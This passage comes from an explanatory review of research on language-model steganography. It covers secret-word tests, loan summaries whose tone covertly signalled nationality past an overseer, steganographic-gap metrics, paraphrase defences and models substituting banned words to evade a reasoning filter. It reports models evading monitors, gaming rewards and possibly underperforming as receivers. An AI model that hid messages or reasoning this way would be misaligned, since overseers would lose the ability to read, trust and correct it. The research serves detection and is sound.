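The printed example is also a semantic hint. The secret word was "jellyfish", and the sender described a musician's work with images of a floating sea creature and a pulsating bell. The receiver used the marine theme to identify the word. The overseer was looking for a hidden object but answered with the musician's name. The overseer lacked the article and had worse instructions. The receiver's prompt gave step-by-step instructions for finding hints and differences, while the overseer got only a short question.

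Instructions can greatly improve a model's ability to read hidden messages. In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (Tailor, Pan and colleagues, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered the messages hidden in 5 of 72 texts, and in 57 when it was told how to extract the hidden symbols. General ability is also a poor guide to which models can read which messages. Of 158 texts that hid messages in one particular way, Gemini 3.5 Flash recovered 157, GPT-5.4-mini 19 and Claude Haiku 4.5 one. Most of these texts came from Gemini itself, so an overseer from another model family might have missed nearly all of them.

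Tailor and colleagues also criticise scoring only whether the receiver gets the message. In 168 of 7,200 texts, a program could recover a message that the receiver had not recovered. A low score in the hidden-word test could likewise mean that the sender hid the word badly, the receiver missed it or the overseer caught it.

Models have generally become better at hiding messages since 2024, though not every newer model has improved. Karpov found that average accuracy at hiding a given sequence of numbers rose from 43 per cent for Claude Opus 4 to 55 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-4.1 did better than the newer GPT-5 models, which refused more often.

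What the overseer knows may matter more than how capable it is. Motwani and colleagues also ran an earlier OpenAI test in which the overseer and receiver had the same information, and the average success rate was below 10 per cent. The tasks differ, so this figure is only roughly comparable with GPT-4's 26 per cent. Dineen and colleagues provide stronger evidence. In their experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol served as sender, receiver and overseer, and the overseer, which had not seen the earlier exchanges, approved every final message.

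## Loan summaries that signalled the applicant's nationality

In the trading experiment, Motwani and colleagues gave GPT-4 a codebook and told it that an overseer was reading. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) did neither. They used reinforcement learning to train a model on a loan task in which the applicant's nationality predicted the rewarded decision. They penalised the model for mentioning nationality, but its decisions still came to depend on it. They called this steganography and believed it was the first case from standard reinforcement learning on a language-model agent.

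### A summary and then a decision

The model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, handled each invented loan application in two steps. It first summarised the factors that mattered for the decision. Then, seeing only that summary, it answered "accept" or "reject", so it was both sender and receiver. The overseer, another copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash that received no further training, rated each summary from 0 to 10 for how far it discussed or alluded to nationality. The model's reward was 1 for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one, minus 0.1 for each point of the overseer's rating.

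Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality was the better guide. They marked an application "accept" if income exceeded expenses and "reject" if not, then reversed the mark on a random 30 per cent. Finally they made every applicant marked "accept" Welsh and every applicant marked "reject" English. Finances therefore predict the rewarded answer 70 per cent of the time, and nationality predicts it always. A model that ignores nationality can average at most

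0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4.

In all five runs the trained model scored above 0.4, while the overseer's penalties stayed below 0.002 out of a maximum of 1. To confirm the cause, Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality on each application, keeping the rewarded answer the same, and the model's reward fell sharply.

One applicant, a 38-year-old teacher, earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When the application said she was Welsh, the model's summary described her debt-to-income ratio as very low. When the application said she was English, the model wrote that she had very little disposable income, called for careful consideration and suggested checking her employment history. Both versions gave the same figures. Elsewhere the model made a fairly good application look doubtful by dwelling on things the form didn't ask for, such as credit history.

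The paper's main subject is a training method, also called MONA, which rewards each step only for its own results, so the summary gets no reward from the decision that follows. With the same data and the same overseer, the model trained this way scored about 0.4 and wrote more neutral summaries, and changing the nationality made little difference. So the slanted summaries came from letting the reward for the decision shape the summary.

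A language model deciding on a loan is already more likely to reject an applicant after reading a gloomy summary, so the model writing the summaries benefits as soon as its tone depends on nationality. The sender of Roger's film reviews lacked this initial advantage.

The penalty seems to have mattered much less. In one run Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed its sign, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. The model still signalled nationality through the summary without mentioning it. The researchers suspect that Gemini tended not to mention nationality even before training. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that oversight drives a model to disguise what it says, but it shows that this overseer missed the signal.

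### Dog-whistling

Karpov calls these summaries dog-whistling, meaning sentiment conveyed in legible text, and rejects the label "steganography". (In politics, a dog whistle is a phrase with an extra meaning for part of the audience, which is closer to a euphemism.) In a post about the same work, Karpov argues that whether a text casts a negative or questioning light depends on the reader, but the text is still legible, whereas steganography always involves writing that an outsider cannot read.

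A variation in the original paper supports Karpov. Farquhar and colleagues scored each summary by giving it to a fixed copy of the model and checking that copy's decision. The sender again learned to put nationality into the summary's sentiment, and the fixed copy's decisions followed that sentiment. Because the copy had never trained alongside the sender, the two could not have worked out a private code, and the tone was a semantic hint.

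The tone of a summary hints only at whether the applicant is a good risk. Nothing in "very little disposable income" suggests that the applicant is English. The overseer was told to look for nationality and national characteristics, and it was arguably right to report that it found none. A much more capable model with the same instructions, reading one summary at a time, might have approved the same text.

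Asking the overseer a better question would have helped more than using a better model. The overseer could make two checks without decoding anything. It could check whether each opinion follows from the figures beside it, and would then object to calling the teacher's finances healthy when she had $355 left at the end of the year. It could also request summaries of two applications that differ only in nationality, as Farquhar and colleagues did in their own test.

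### How much each reader gains from a text

Karpov's argument rests on reading the summaries and judging that their meaning is plain. Anwar and colleagues propose to measure this instead, with the steganographic gap. The calculation starts with a question that has a known answer, Y. X is the background that a reader has in any case, Z is the suspect text, and u is the score for a given answer. V is the set of ways in which a particular reader could turn what it sees into an answer, and d is one of those ways. The reader's best average score without the text is

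U(Y | X) = max over d in V of E[u(Y, d(X))],

and its best average score with the text is

U(Y | X, Z) = max over d in V of E[u(Y, d(X, Z))].

The difference is the information in the text that this reader can use:

I = U(Y | X, Z) − U(Y | X).

Anwar and colleagues calculate I for the receiver and again for the sentinel, and subtract:

Δ = I_rec − I_sen.

Dividing by the receiver's gain gives the normalised gap:

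Δ / I_rec = 1 − I_sen / I_rec.

When both gains are positive and the receiver's is larger, the normalised gap is the share of the receiver's usable information that the sentinel cannot use. A reader can always ignore the text, so usable information, I, should never be negative. To ensure this, Anwar and colleagues set a reader's score with the text to the higher of its measured scores with and without the text.

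In the tender case, suppose either reader guesses correctly half the time whether a rival has bid. With the coded sign-off, the receiver is always right and the sentinel is still right only half the time, so the receiver gains 0.5, the sentinel gains 0, and the normalised gap is 1. With the advice to check the figures, suppose both are right 90 per cent of the time. Both then gain 0.4 and the gap is 0. If the sentinel were right only 70 per cent of the time with that advice, its gain would be 0.2 and the normalised gap would be 0.5.

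Cachin's definition is closely related. Suppose the task is to tell whether a text contains a hidden message, and the receiver always knows. Anwar and colleagues prove that, against a sentinel able to run any statistical test, the normalised gap equals 1 − TV. TV, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between each text's probability with and without a hidden message. If an office splits its sign-offs 90 to 10 normally and 50 to 50 when using the code, TV is ½(0.4 + 0.4) = 0.4, so the gap on a single notice is 0.6. Under perfect security, TV is 0 and the gap is 1.

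### A rerun with the tone planted

Anwar and colleagues then repeated the loan task with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. It did not learn to use tone on its own, so they trained it for 1,000 steps to write favourable summaries for Welsh applicants and unfavourable ones for English applicants without naming the nationality, then for another 2,000 steps on the loan task. After this training, the model's decisions were right about 90 per cent of the time, compared with the 70 per cent possible from finances alone.

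Because the experimenters had planted the tone, the rerun tests whether the gap correctly identifies a known semantic hint. It does not show whether a model would find such a hint unprompted, or what Gemini's summaries contained. The trained model was the receiver, and the same model before training was the sentinel. Both saw the application with the nationality removed and used the summary to answer two questions.

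| Question | Receiver's accuracy | Sentinel's accuracy | Receiver's gain | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which decision is right? | 88% | 88% | 0.11 | −1.00 |
| English or Welsh? | 44% | 46% | 0.00 | 0.00 |

With the summary, both readers were right about the decision 88 per cent of the time, as one would expect of an open signal. The normalised gap was −1.00 because the sentinel started from a lower accuracy and gained twice as much as the receiver, about 0.22 compared with 0.11. Subtracting these gains from 88 per cent implies that, without the summary, the receiver was right about 77 per cent of the time and the sentinel about 66 per cent. These figures are rough. A reader that cannot see the nationality should average no more than 70 per cent, so the receiver's 77 may partly reflect a lucky sample.

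The normalised gap has a maximum of 1 but no minimum, and it becomes unstable when the receiver gains little. The plain difference here is −0.11. If the receiver had gained 0.01 and the sentinel 0.12, the plain difference would have been the same, but the normalised gap would have been −11.

On nationality, the receiver gained nothing, so the normalised gap is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. The printed 0.00 makes sense only as the plain difference. That difference is also ambiguous, because it is zero both when two readers understand a text perfectly and when neither can read it at all. An auditor has to look at the two gains separately to know which has happened.

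It is also doubtful that the summaries kept nationality secret. Anwar and colleagues conclude that neither model could decode it, despite their best efforts with the prompts. In this data, however, the right decision and the nationality always go together. Either reader could predict the decision 88 per cent of the time, so anyone who knew that Welsh applicants were the ones accepted could identify nationality equally often. The readers lacked a fact about the bank's decisions that an auditor with its records could easily find. (An appendix to the same paper says that the original task favoured English applicants, but Farquhar and colleagues report the reverse, and the rerun also favoured the Welsh.)

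### A possible shift to a private code

The rerun followed the original experiment only part of the way. Farquhar and colleagues report in an appendix that the signal changed with longer training. They gave the summaries to a copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash that had not been trained on the task, and compared its reward, f, with the trained model's reward, r. They call

(r − f) / r

the learned decision advantage. It was low early in training, when the summaries worked almost as well for the untrained copy. It then rose gradually, ending close to the value for the model trained with MONA, which was about 50 per cent. Farquhar and colleagues infer that the model began with a strategy that needed no coordination between its two steps. Later it found a better one, in which the deciding step became better at decoding nationality and the untrained copy did worse.

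Anwar and colleagues interpret this as a shift from a public encoding to a private one with a positive gap. They believe their own run reached only the public stage because their model was less capable and further training was unstable.

An open signal such as tone could plausibly develop into an arbitrary one. Once tone gives the receiver some information, the receiver can start to learn which other features of a summary go with acceptance, and the sender can then exaggerate those features.

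But an advantage of 50 per cent does not establish a private code, because the MONA model had the same advantage while writing summaries that did not depend on nationality. At a reward of 0.4, this advantage implies a reward of 0.2 for the untrained copy, which corresponds to accuracies of 70 and 60 per cent. The MONA model had presumably learned how this bank decides, for example that income and expenses matter and a doctorate does not. The model trained in the ordinary way could have learned the same thing, which may explain some of its advantage.

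The trained reader may also have learned how worried a summary must sound before it should reject the applicant. Suppose that late in training every summary sounds worried, and those for English applicants sound slightly more so. An untrained reader might notice the difference in tone but still reject nearly everyone. It would do badly even though it could detect the signal, and a few examples of past decisions could correct the problem.

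A rough calculation also suggests that the signal was at most partly private. If the ordinarily trained model's reward was close to 1, an advantage of 50 per cent leaves the untrained copy with about 0.5, or 75 per cent of decisions right. That is more than finances alone allow, so the untrained copy would have been picking up some of the nationality signal.

The timing is better evidence for a private code than the final number, because the advantage grew as the trained model improved and the untrained copy got worse. Still, this advantage is not a steganographic gap, because the calculation leaves out how well each reader could do without the summary. A fairer outside reader would be a model trained on the bank's decisions using neutral summaries. Anwar and colleagues use such a sentinel when they plant codes in the same task, but nobody has reported running one on the late summaries from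 the original experiment.

Farquhar and colleagues also saw arbitrary signals appear briefly in an auction experiment that they left out of their main results. Two agents could earn more by taking turns winning at a very low price. During training, they sometimes stated their spending limits openly or hinted at them by promising not to push hard. They also tried encoding a high or low limit in the size of the opening bid. The agents went back to ordinary bidding even though these habits brought higher rewards. Farquhar and colleagues blame the training set-up, which had to update several agents over long sequences of auctions.

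### When the gap can mislead

An auditor can use the gap only if they can intercept a text, show it to both readers and test their responses without causing real harm. Anwar and colleagues note that a model's written reasoning usually meets these conditions. The result still depends on the question, the sentinel and how hard each reader tries.

A test with a simple letter cipher, which scrambles words but leaves numbers alone, shows how the gap depends on the question. When the question was about the answer to a mathematics problem, the sentinel could follow the numbers, so the gap stayed near zero and an auditor who asked only this question would have found nothing hidden. When the question was whether the text mentioned being tested, the gap rose steeply with the share of words in cipher.

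Asking more questions helps but cannot guarantee that a hidden message will be detected. Anwar and colleagues prove that, for any finite list of questions, a sender could hide a bit that is irrelevant to all of them. A longer list never makes evasion easier, since the hidden message must then be useless for more purposes. The gap also excludes harmless hidden marks that are irrelevant to the questions, such as a watermark that identifies which company's model wrote a text.

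A test can also miss a code if it leaves out information the receiver normally has. Suppose that on even dates "Kind regards" means a rival has bid, and on odd dates it means none has. A receiver tested without the date learns nothing from the sign-off, so the gap is zero, even though in normal use the receiver knows the date and can tell whether a rival has bid. Anwar and colleagues prove that such cases exist in general, and warn that the missing information could be the model's own belief about whether it is being tested.

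The choice of sentinel can produce the opposite error. A sentinel that is worse at the task, or refuses to do it, gains less from an openly written text, which creates a positive gap even though the text contains no code. In another experiment, Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to write its reasoning in cipher and asked other models to find a secret in it. After training on 6,000 examples, the normalised gap was 0.20 with ordinary GPT-4.1 as the sentinel and 1.00 with GPT-5. GPT-5 had often returned an empty answer, apparently declining to work on the scrambled text. Someone who used only GPT-5 would have concluded that an outsider could not recover the secret at all.

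This is one case of a wider problem. The formulas refer to the best each reader could do, but experimenters observe only what it does with a particular prompt, and in most of these tests the readers had to answer without working through the problem first. The measured gap is too large if the sentinel could have done better, and too small if the receiver could have. Comparing several sentinels helps, because a gap that persists against capable and cooperative ones is harder to blame on a weak or uncooperative sentinel. Even then, the gap shows only that the sentinel cannot use some of the information, not that anyone meant to hide it.

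A receiver might also do badly on purpose. Anwar and colleagues argue that this is harder than it sounds, because a receiver that ignored the text would look suspicious. It would have to match the sentinel's performance to bring the gap to zero, and the auditor can keep the choice of sentinel secret or use several. This defence works best if the auditor also knows how well the receiver performs in normal use, since otherwise a poor score may look like a lack of ability.

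Finally, a receiver may not act on a message until after the test ends. The loan task avoids this problem because the decision comes straight after the summary. But an agent that keeps notes and works for weeks could read a hidden instruction during the test, behave exactly like the sentinel, and follow the instruction later.

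## Six planted codes and the paraphrase test

An auditor needs a suitable question and a suitable sentinel to measure a steganographic gap, but seems to need neither for the paraphrase test. The test involves rewording a text and checking whether a signal survives. Auditors usually infer that the signal was a code in the wording if it disappears, and part of what the text openly means if it survives. Anthropic has relied on a version of this inference when checking its Claude models for hidden reasoning. Anwar and colleagues tested the inference by planting six known codes in texts and then rewording the texts.

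### Retraining on reworded reasoning

Anthropic's method comes from *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* (Roger, 2025). Suppose a model has learned to store a bit in its working by choosing a numbered or a bulleted list, and to use that bit several lines later. A reader would see only ordinary mathematics. To look for codes of this sort, Roger collected 10,000 correct samples of mathematical working from an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and had an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reword them. Roger then trained one copy of the base model, which had not yet learned to reason in this way, to imitate the original working, and a second copy to imitate the reworded version. If the reasoning had depended partly on the choice of list, the second copy should have solved fewer problems than the first.

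The two copies scored almost the same on a standard set of mathematics problems. The working mattered, because copies that learned to leave it blank, or to count to 3,000 before answering, did poorly. Scores were slightly lower when Roger reworded the text in separate chunks, which made its style less consistent.

Anthropic repeated the test for the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, its February 2026 report on testing the model. It used 11,000 samples of reasoning from a version of the model late in training, and a paraphraser with new instructions that made it copy less of the original. The two retrained copies again scored very similarly, this time on a 2025 mathematics competition. Anthropic concluded that whatever the paraphraser removed had contributed little to the model's performance, and inferred from this that people can probably understand most of the information the model uses on mathematics.

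That last step does not follow from the test alone. A code in the content of the working, such as which of two valid methods the model tries first, would survive a faithful rewording and could help both copies equally. In the comments on the 2025 post, Roger called such codes the greater worry, but guessed that current models use them as little as they use codes in wording.

The test also covers only information that helps with mathematics. A code for whether a rival has bid for a contract would not help a model to solve an equation, so removing it would not change the score. In the same card, Anthropic describes asking Claude Opus 4.6 to complete a harmful side task without arousing a monitor's suspicion. The model's reasoning referred to the side task 26 per cent of the time, down from 74 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic thinks the newer model was better either at avoiding the subject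 or at mentioning it in less suspicious ways, but the mathematics test cannot show which.

Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, again included a section on ruling out encoded content. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published that September, has no such section, but it has one on how well the model can control what its reasoning contains. The model was among the most capable Anthropic had tested at this and at completing covert side tasks undetected, which the company took as weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor. Such control would help a model write in code, but it does not show that the model does so.

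### Six codes for one fact

Anwar and colleagues returned to the loan task, in which nationality always predicts the rewarded decision and finances predict it only about 70 per cent of the time. By their account, the rewarded decision in this version was to accept every English applicant and reject every Welsh one. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, on summaries in which one feature, the code, signalled the applicant's nationality. The model learned to write such summaries and to make decisions from them. Two of the six codes were in formatting, two in wording and two in meaning.

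One of the two codes carried by meaning used a neutral summary for English applicants and a sceptical memo for Welsh ones. The memo criticised applications for lacking details, such as a credit history, that applicants were never asked for on the form. Farquhar and colleagues had seen the same pattern in the original experiment. The other code presented the same facts favourably or unfavourably. For example, it might treat an applicant's education as a sign of earning potential or of overqualification.

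Anwar and colleagues then reworded 1,000 new summaries for each code in two ways. The mild paraphraser used instructions adapted from Roger's, which told it to keep every detail and preserve the structure. The aggressive one had instructions to disrupt formatting, word choice and sentence structure while keeping the content. Before rewording, the trained reader made the right decision every time with all six codes. Afterwards its accuracy was as follows:

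| Code | Location | Mild rewording | Aggressive rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headings in capitals or lower case | Formatting | 100% | 61% |
| Numbered or bulleted list | Formatting | 96% | 74% |
| "Employment" or "job" | Wording | 84% | 38% |
| Active or passive voice | Wording | 50% | 52% |
| Neutral summary or sceptical memo | Meaning | 100% | 95% |
| Favourable or unfavourable reading | Meaning | 100% | 100% |

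The mild paraphraser fully removed only the code based on active and passive voice. It left the list code almost intact, although both Roger and Anthropic give numbered and bulleted lists as their example of what their test should catch. This result tests Anthropic's paraphrasers only indirectly, because they were different models working on mathematics, and the one for Claude Opus 4.6 had revised instructions.

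Neither paraphraser removed the codes carried by meaning. After the aggressive rewording, about 83 per cent of the two-word sequences in the favourable and unfavourable summaries were new, yet the trained reader still made no mistakes. *Conceptual Steganography* (Zhou and May, 2026) likewise found, with four other models, that signals carried by reasoning style survived paraphrase better than keywords did.

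The 38 per cent for "employment" and "job" is worse than guessing. Reversing each of the reader's decisions would have given 62 per cent, so some of the signal survived in reversed form. A likely reason is that a paraphraser told to change words often swaps the two. A commenter on Roger's post had raised a similar concern, that if a paraphraser consistently turns one kind of list into another, a fresh model can learn the converted code as easily as the original. Roger replied that the reworded texts looked more uniform than the originals and also varied at random, both of which should weaken a code, but he agreed that it was unclear by how much.

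Even a perfect paraphraser would only show whether a signal depends on wording or meaning. Researchers would still need an outside reader to tell a private code from an open hint.

### Why either result is ambiguous

The difficulty with the retraining test can be put in a simple formula. Let k be the number of points that a code adds to the score of a fresh model trained on the original text, and r the share of that benefit that rewording removes. Let L be the number of points lost because rewording damages ordinary content. The difference between the two copies is then

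D = rk + L.

If the copies score the same, there may have been no code. But r may also be zero because the code survived the rewording and both copies learned it, or k may be zero because the fresh model couldn't learn the code from the examples, even though the original model used it. If the copy trained on reworded text does worse, the paraphraser may have removed a useful code or useful reasoning, or the reworded text may be harder to learn from.

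Roger roughly estimated how much hidden reasoning could have gone unnoticed. After looking at the reworded texts, Roger thought the rewording must have broken at least a fifth of any code in the wording. If r is at least 0.2 and L is zero, k is at most five times D. Roger's limit was about 7 points, which implies a measured difference of about 1.4. Writing out the working was worth more than 50 points, so Roger did not find the limit very alarming. A difference of 5 points on a future model would be much more worrying, because a code could then account for 25 points by the same calculation.

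The results for the six codes cast doubt on both assumptions. If a fall in the trained reader's accuracy from 100 to 50 per cent means that a code was completely removed, the mild paraphraser removed 8 per cent of the list code, 32 per cent of the "employment" code, all of the active and passive code, and none of the other three. So r was below a fifth for four of the six codes. One of those four is in wording or formatting, the kind of code Roger's test was designed to find, and another is just as simple.

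More aggressive rewording increases r for formatting and wording, but it also increases L. Anwar and colleagues had a model compare 100 summaries for each code with their reworded versions. It found that the aggressive paraphraser had damaged the content of 12 to 24 per cent of them, depending on the code, compared with at most 6 per cent for the mild one. In one case, expenses of $18,742 a year became $18,742 a month. In another, 12 years of employment became "a decade and a half".

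These errors affected decisions. Anwar and colleagues also reworded 2,000 summaries that contained no code and gave them to a model trained on ordinary summaries. The aggressive rewording lowered the model's accuracy from 69 to 66 per cent. The model became slightly better at accepting the applicants it should accept, but its accuracy on those it should reject fell from 67 to 59 per cent, because vague wording had hidden high expenses and other bad signs. An auditor who applied Roger's factor of five to that overall 3-point loss would allow for a code worth 15 points in texts that contained no code.

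### What the sentinel failed to read

Anwar and colleagues argue that comparing readers is more reliable, because an auditor doesn't have to remove the code to find it. Their sentinel was a model trained on 1,500 ordinary summaries, so it had learned how the bank decides but had never seen the codes. Without a summary, both readers could only guess, so the steganographic gap here is the difference in their accuracy. It ranged from 27 to 52 points across the six codes.

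A sentinel that made full use of the finances would be right about 70 per cent of the time, leaving a gap of about 30 points. The measured gap was close to this for four of the codes. For the headings it was 52 points, because the sentinel was right only 47.8 per cent of the time. It had trained on short bulleted summaries, but these were long and full of hedging, and it tended to accept every applicant. When Anwar and colleagues had it rewrite each summary in its own style before deciding, its accuracy rose to 65.2 per cent. About 17 of the 52 points therefore came from the sentinel's failure to read unfamiliar prose, not from the headings.

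The same remedy did not help with the sceptical memos, where the gap was 48 points. Anwar and colleagues suggest that the invented concerns misled the sentinel, while the trained reader knew to ignore them. This is hard to reconcile with their account of the data, in which the sceptical memos were about Welsh applicants and the right decision was to reject those applicants. A sentinel that took the concerns seriously would have been right. The explanation would make sense if the right decision in this version was actually to accept Welsh applicants, as in the original task. Otherwise the sentinel must have failed for some other reason.

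The direction matters even more for the favourable and unfavourable readings, where the gap was 28 points. If the data were as described, the favourable summaries were for applicants whom the bank accepted. A reader would need no secret agreement to understand that, and would have made the right decision every time by following the tone. The sentinel was right 72 per cent of the time, about as often as the finances alone allowed. It did no better than with the two wording codes (73 and 74 per cent), whose meaning it had no way of knowing, so it seems to have looked at the finances and ignored the tone.

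On this reading the signal was a semantic hint, and the gap reflects how the sentinel had learned to decide. In the rerun of the original experiment, an untrained sentinel used tone as successfully as the receiver did. Training a sentinel on ordinary summaries teaches it the bank's habits, but may also teach it to disregard a tone that an untrained model would notice. Using both kinds of sentinel would be safer. If the bank had accepted the Welsh, a favourable summary would have meant rejection. That would be much closer to a private code, because an outsider who followed the tone would get every decision wrong.

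Anwar and colleagues also measured the gap after rewording, to see whether it would show that a code had gone. For active and passive voice, the mild paraphraser lowered the gap from 27 points to −23, past the expected zero. The trained reader was by then guessing, apparently because it had learned to rely on the code alone, while the sentinel could still use the finances. A model that had learned to combine a code with the finances would lose less when the code disappeared, so the loss would be harder to notice in a retraining test.

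All six codes were also unusually clean, since each used one known feature and the reader could decode it perfectly. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that a code learned through reinforcement learning might be noisier and easier to destroy, so their results show that paraphrasing can fail but not how often it would. Mathematical working may also leave less room than a loan summary for codes carried by meaning.

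They also did not carry out the retraining. Researchers could plant a known code in mathematical working and put it through Anthropic's whole procedure. This positive control would show whether a fresh model can learn a code from about 10,000 examples, and whether the paraphraser removes it. Without this control, equal scores are weak evidence that a model has no code.

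## Banned words replaced in a model's reasoning

In *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025) banned certain words from small models' written reasoning and watched what the models wrote in their place. The overseer was a filter that deducted points when it found exact strings of characters in the reasoning. The models earned points for right answers. Nobody told them to hide anything, whereas Anwar and colleagues planted the six codes themselves.

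The experiment imitates a developer who penalises a model for reasoning openly about cheating but leaves the reward for cheating in place. Skaf and colleagues gave the models harmless tasks and banned them from using words they would normally need to reach the answer.

### Multiplication signs and coins

In the first task, a 3-billion-parameter model had to multiply two numbers, such as 234 and 789, by writing out the steps. When the filter banned the asterisk, the model wrote "times". When the filter also banned "times" and several similar words, the model used a typesetting command for a multiplication dot. The researchers then banned about 70 alternatives suggested by another language model, and the model switched to a different character that looks like an asterisk. *Can LLMs learn Steganographic Reasoning via RL?*, an earlier report on the same work, also describes a logic puzzle in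 which a model replaced the banned nonsense word "tumpus" with "tumpsus".

These are all cases of overseer exploitation. Anyone who read the model's reasoning would understand it, and the numbers were visible throughout. McCarthy and colleagues describe the replacements as hacks of the filter.

In the second task, the filter was harder to evade with synonyms. The model was told which side of a coin was up at the start and whether each later flip matched the one before, and it had to name the final side. The filter banned "Heads", "Tails" and their initials. In one run the model wrote R for heads and L for tails. In others it used S and D, or P and D, and once it used look-alike versions of H and T.

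R and L have no obvious connection with heads and tails, so they are closer to a code. S and D are less clearly a code. A commenter on the earlier report suggested that they might just stand for "same" and "different", which is how the problem describes the flips. McCarthy and colleagues read the S in one printed answer as "same", although R and L in that answer seemed to mean heads and tails.

A careful reader could quickly work out even R and L. If the coin starts on heads and the next three flips land different, same and different, it must show tails, tails and heads. If the model writes L, L and R, then L means tails and R means heads, and the final answer, "Heads", confirms it. The commenter thought the same model might have spotted its own substitution as overseer.

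The model got around the filter in every run of the multiplication task, but in only one of the three final runs of the coin task. Some coin runs stalled even though the model only had to change an H to almost any other letter. A model doing arithmetic will already write "times" now and then, which reinforcement learning can strengthen, but it is unlikely to write R for heads. Learning sped up when the researchers mixed ready-made solutions into the training, which suggests that the model had trouble finding a substitute, not using one.

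### Whether the model used the letters

Skaf and colleagues call reasoning steganographic if it is both obfuscated, meaning that the overseer does not detect it, and load-bearing, meaning that the model solves the task using the particular words it wrote. The second condition rules out empty text and filler, such as the full stops in Karpov's comparison.

To test the second condition, Skaf and colleagues gave the model 320 coin problems and varied how much of the opening of its reasoning they wrote for it. The model was right 98 per cent of the time when they wrote nothing or only the label for the first flip. Accuracy fell to 56 per cent when they also filled in R as the first result, regardless of the problem, and to 55 per cent when they filled in L.

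A model that relied fully on the letters should score about 50 per cent. The forced letter would be correct on roughly half the problems, and on the rest the model would carry the error through to the end. If the model follows a wrong letter a fraction f of the time, and otherwise performs as usual, its accuracy in per cent is about

98 − 48f.

A score of 55 or 56 gives an f of nearly 0.9, so the model would have followed the wrong letter about nine times in ten.

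A model that guessed because the forced beginning disrupted its reasoning would also score about 50 per cent. But only a model that relied on the letter should still score about 98 per cent on the problems where the letter happened to be right. Skaf and colleagues give only the overall figures, but they read some of the answers and saw the model continue as if the forced letter were true, which favours the explanation that it relied on the letter. They did not run the forced-letter test on the multiplication task or the third task.

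### Names that the filter had never penalised

In the third task, a 7-billion-parameter model read short stories and answered questions about what the characters knew or believed, such as where one character expected another to look for a briefcase. The filter penalised the characters' names. Skaf and colleagues then tested the model on stories with names that had not appeared in training.

The model used fewer names in both sets of stories, and replacements became more common in both almost as soon as the penalties began. Its scores dipped when names had nearly vanished and recovered as the replacements spread. Skaf and colleagues infer from this that the model needed some way to refer to the characters. It had therefore learned more than a list of substitutes for particular names.

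The substitutes the model learned were mostly easy to read. They included nicknames, initials, changes of capitals and Chinese versions of names. A person can easily recognize "ADDISON", though a filter looking for "Addison" misses it. Other examples look as much like confusion as like a code. In one, the reasoning goes back and forth over whether "Sharon" is a typo for "Samuel", and in another it considers whether somebody is called "Mixology". In an early run, the model wrote "j" for both Julia and Joshua, so even a receiver who knew the rule could not have told them apart by the letter alone.

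Such a habit can start easily. In that early run, the instructions asked for answers in lower case, and the model began writing names in lower case too, which got them past the filter. The researchers removed the instruction from later runs.

Skaf and colleagues worry that penalizing a model for something trivial, such as swearing, could teach it to disguise its reasoning, and that it could later disguise dangerous plans in the same way. Their result makes this more plausible, but their model only extended the habit from some names to others. They leave open whether disguise would spread from one kind of subject to another.

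### Concealed presence or unequal access

Under Skaf and colleagues' definition, almost any rewording can be steganographic if the overseer is weak enough. If the overseer were only a word filter, even the plain disclosure in the tender case, "Another firm has made an offer", would qualify, as long as the receiver used it. They accept this, and say that reasoning hidden from one monitor may be plain to a more powerful one. McCarthy and colleagues wrote in the earlier report that what matters in the end is whether models can get past their monitors, not whether they learn pure steganography.

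Karpov objects that nothing was hidden. The letters appear openly in reasoning that is obviously about a coin, and an overseer could stop the model partway through and ask what they mean. Karpov calls this ciphered reasoning, in which legible symbols take on a new meaning. That description fits R and L better than "times", which kept its ordinary meaning.

Asking the model is a useful check, but it works only if the model answers honestly and completely. Karpov suggests that R and L mean "right" and "left", but an overseer who knew this still would not know which letter meant heads.

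Schulz and colleagues also say that the reasoning stayed legible and was not hidden in innocent text. They class the work as encoded reasoning, which is hard to read but not disguised as something harmless. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* distinguishes steganography from what it calls linguistic drift, in which a model develops its own language. If a reader cannot tell that the text contains something they do not understand, it is steganography. If they can tell, and a clear explanation would make sense of it, it is linguistic drift. R and L would count as linguistic drift, while "times" needs no explanation.

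Anwar and colleagues take the other side. They use "steganographic" and "encoded" interchangeably of reasoning, and ask whether the receiver can get more out of a text than a sentinel can. To test this with codewords, they trained three models on the coin task. The first used no codewords, the second wrote "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails, and the third could also write "East" for heads and "West" for tails. Each model then acted as receiver or sentinel, and had to name the final side without first working through the problem. The normalised gap is the share of the receiver's gain from the text that the sentinel missed.

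| Receiver's codewords | Sentinel's codewords | Receiver's gain | Sentinel's gain | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two pairs | None | 0.52 | about 0.04 | 0.92 |
| One pair | None | 0.50 | about 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Two pairs | One pair | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.29 |

Guessing is right half the time, so a gain of about 0.5 is close to the maximum. The receivers could use almost everything in the text, while a sentinel with no knowledge of the codewords got very little from two pairs of them.

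Some of the gap may reflect a difference in skill at the task. The model without codewords gained only 0.35 from its own plain reasoning. If it could never gain more than that from any text, the normalised gap in the first row would be 1 − 0.35/0.52, or about 0.33, even if the receiver had written in plain English. That figure is too high if the model gained little because its own reasoning was less helpful. Even with a gap of 0.33 from skill, most of the 0.92 would be due to the codewords.

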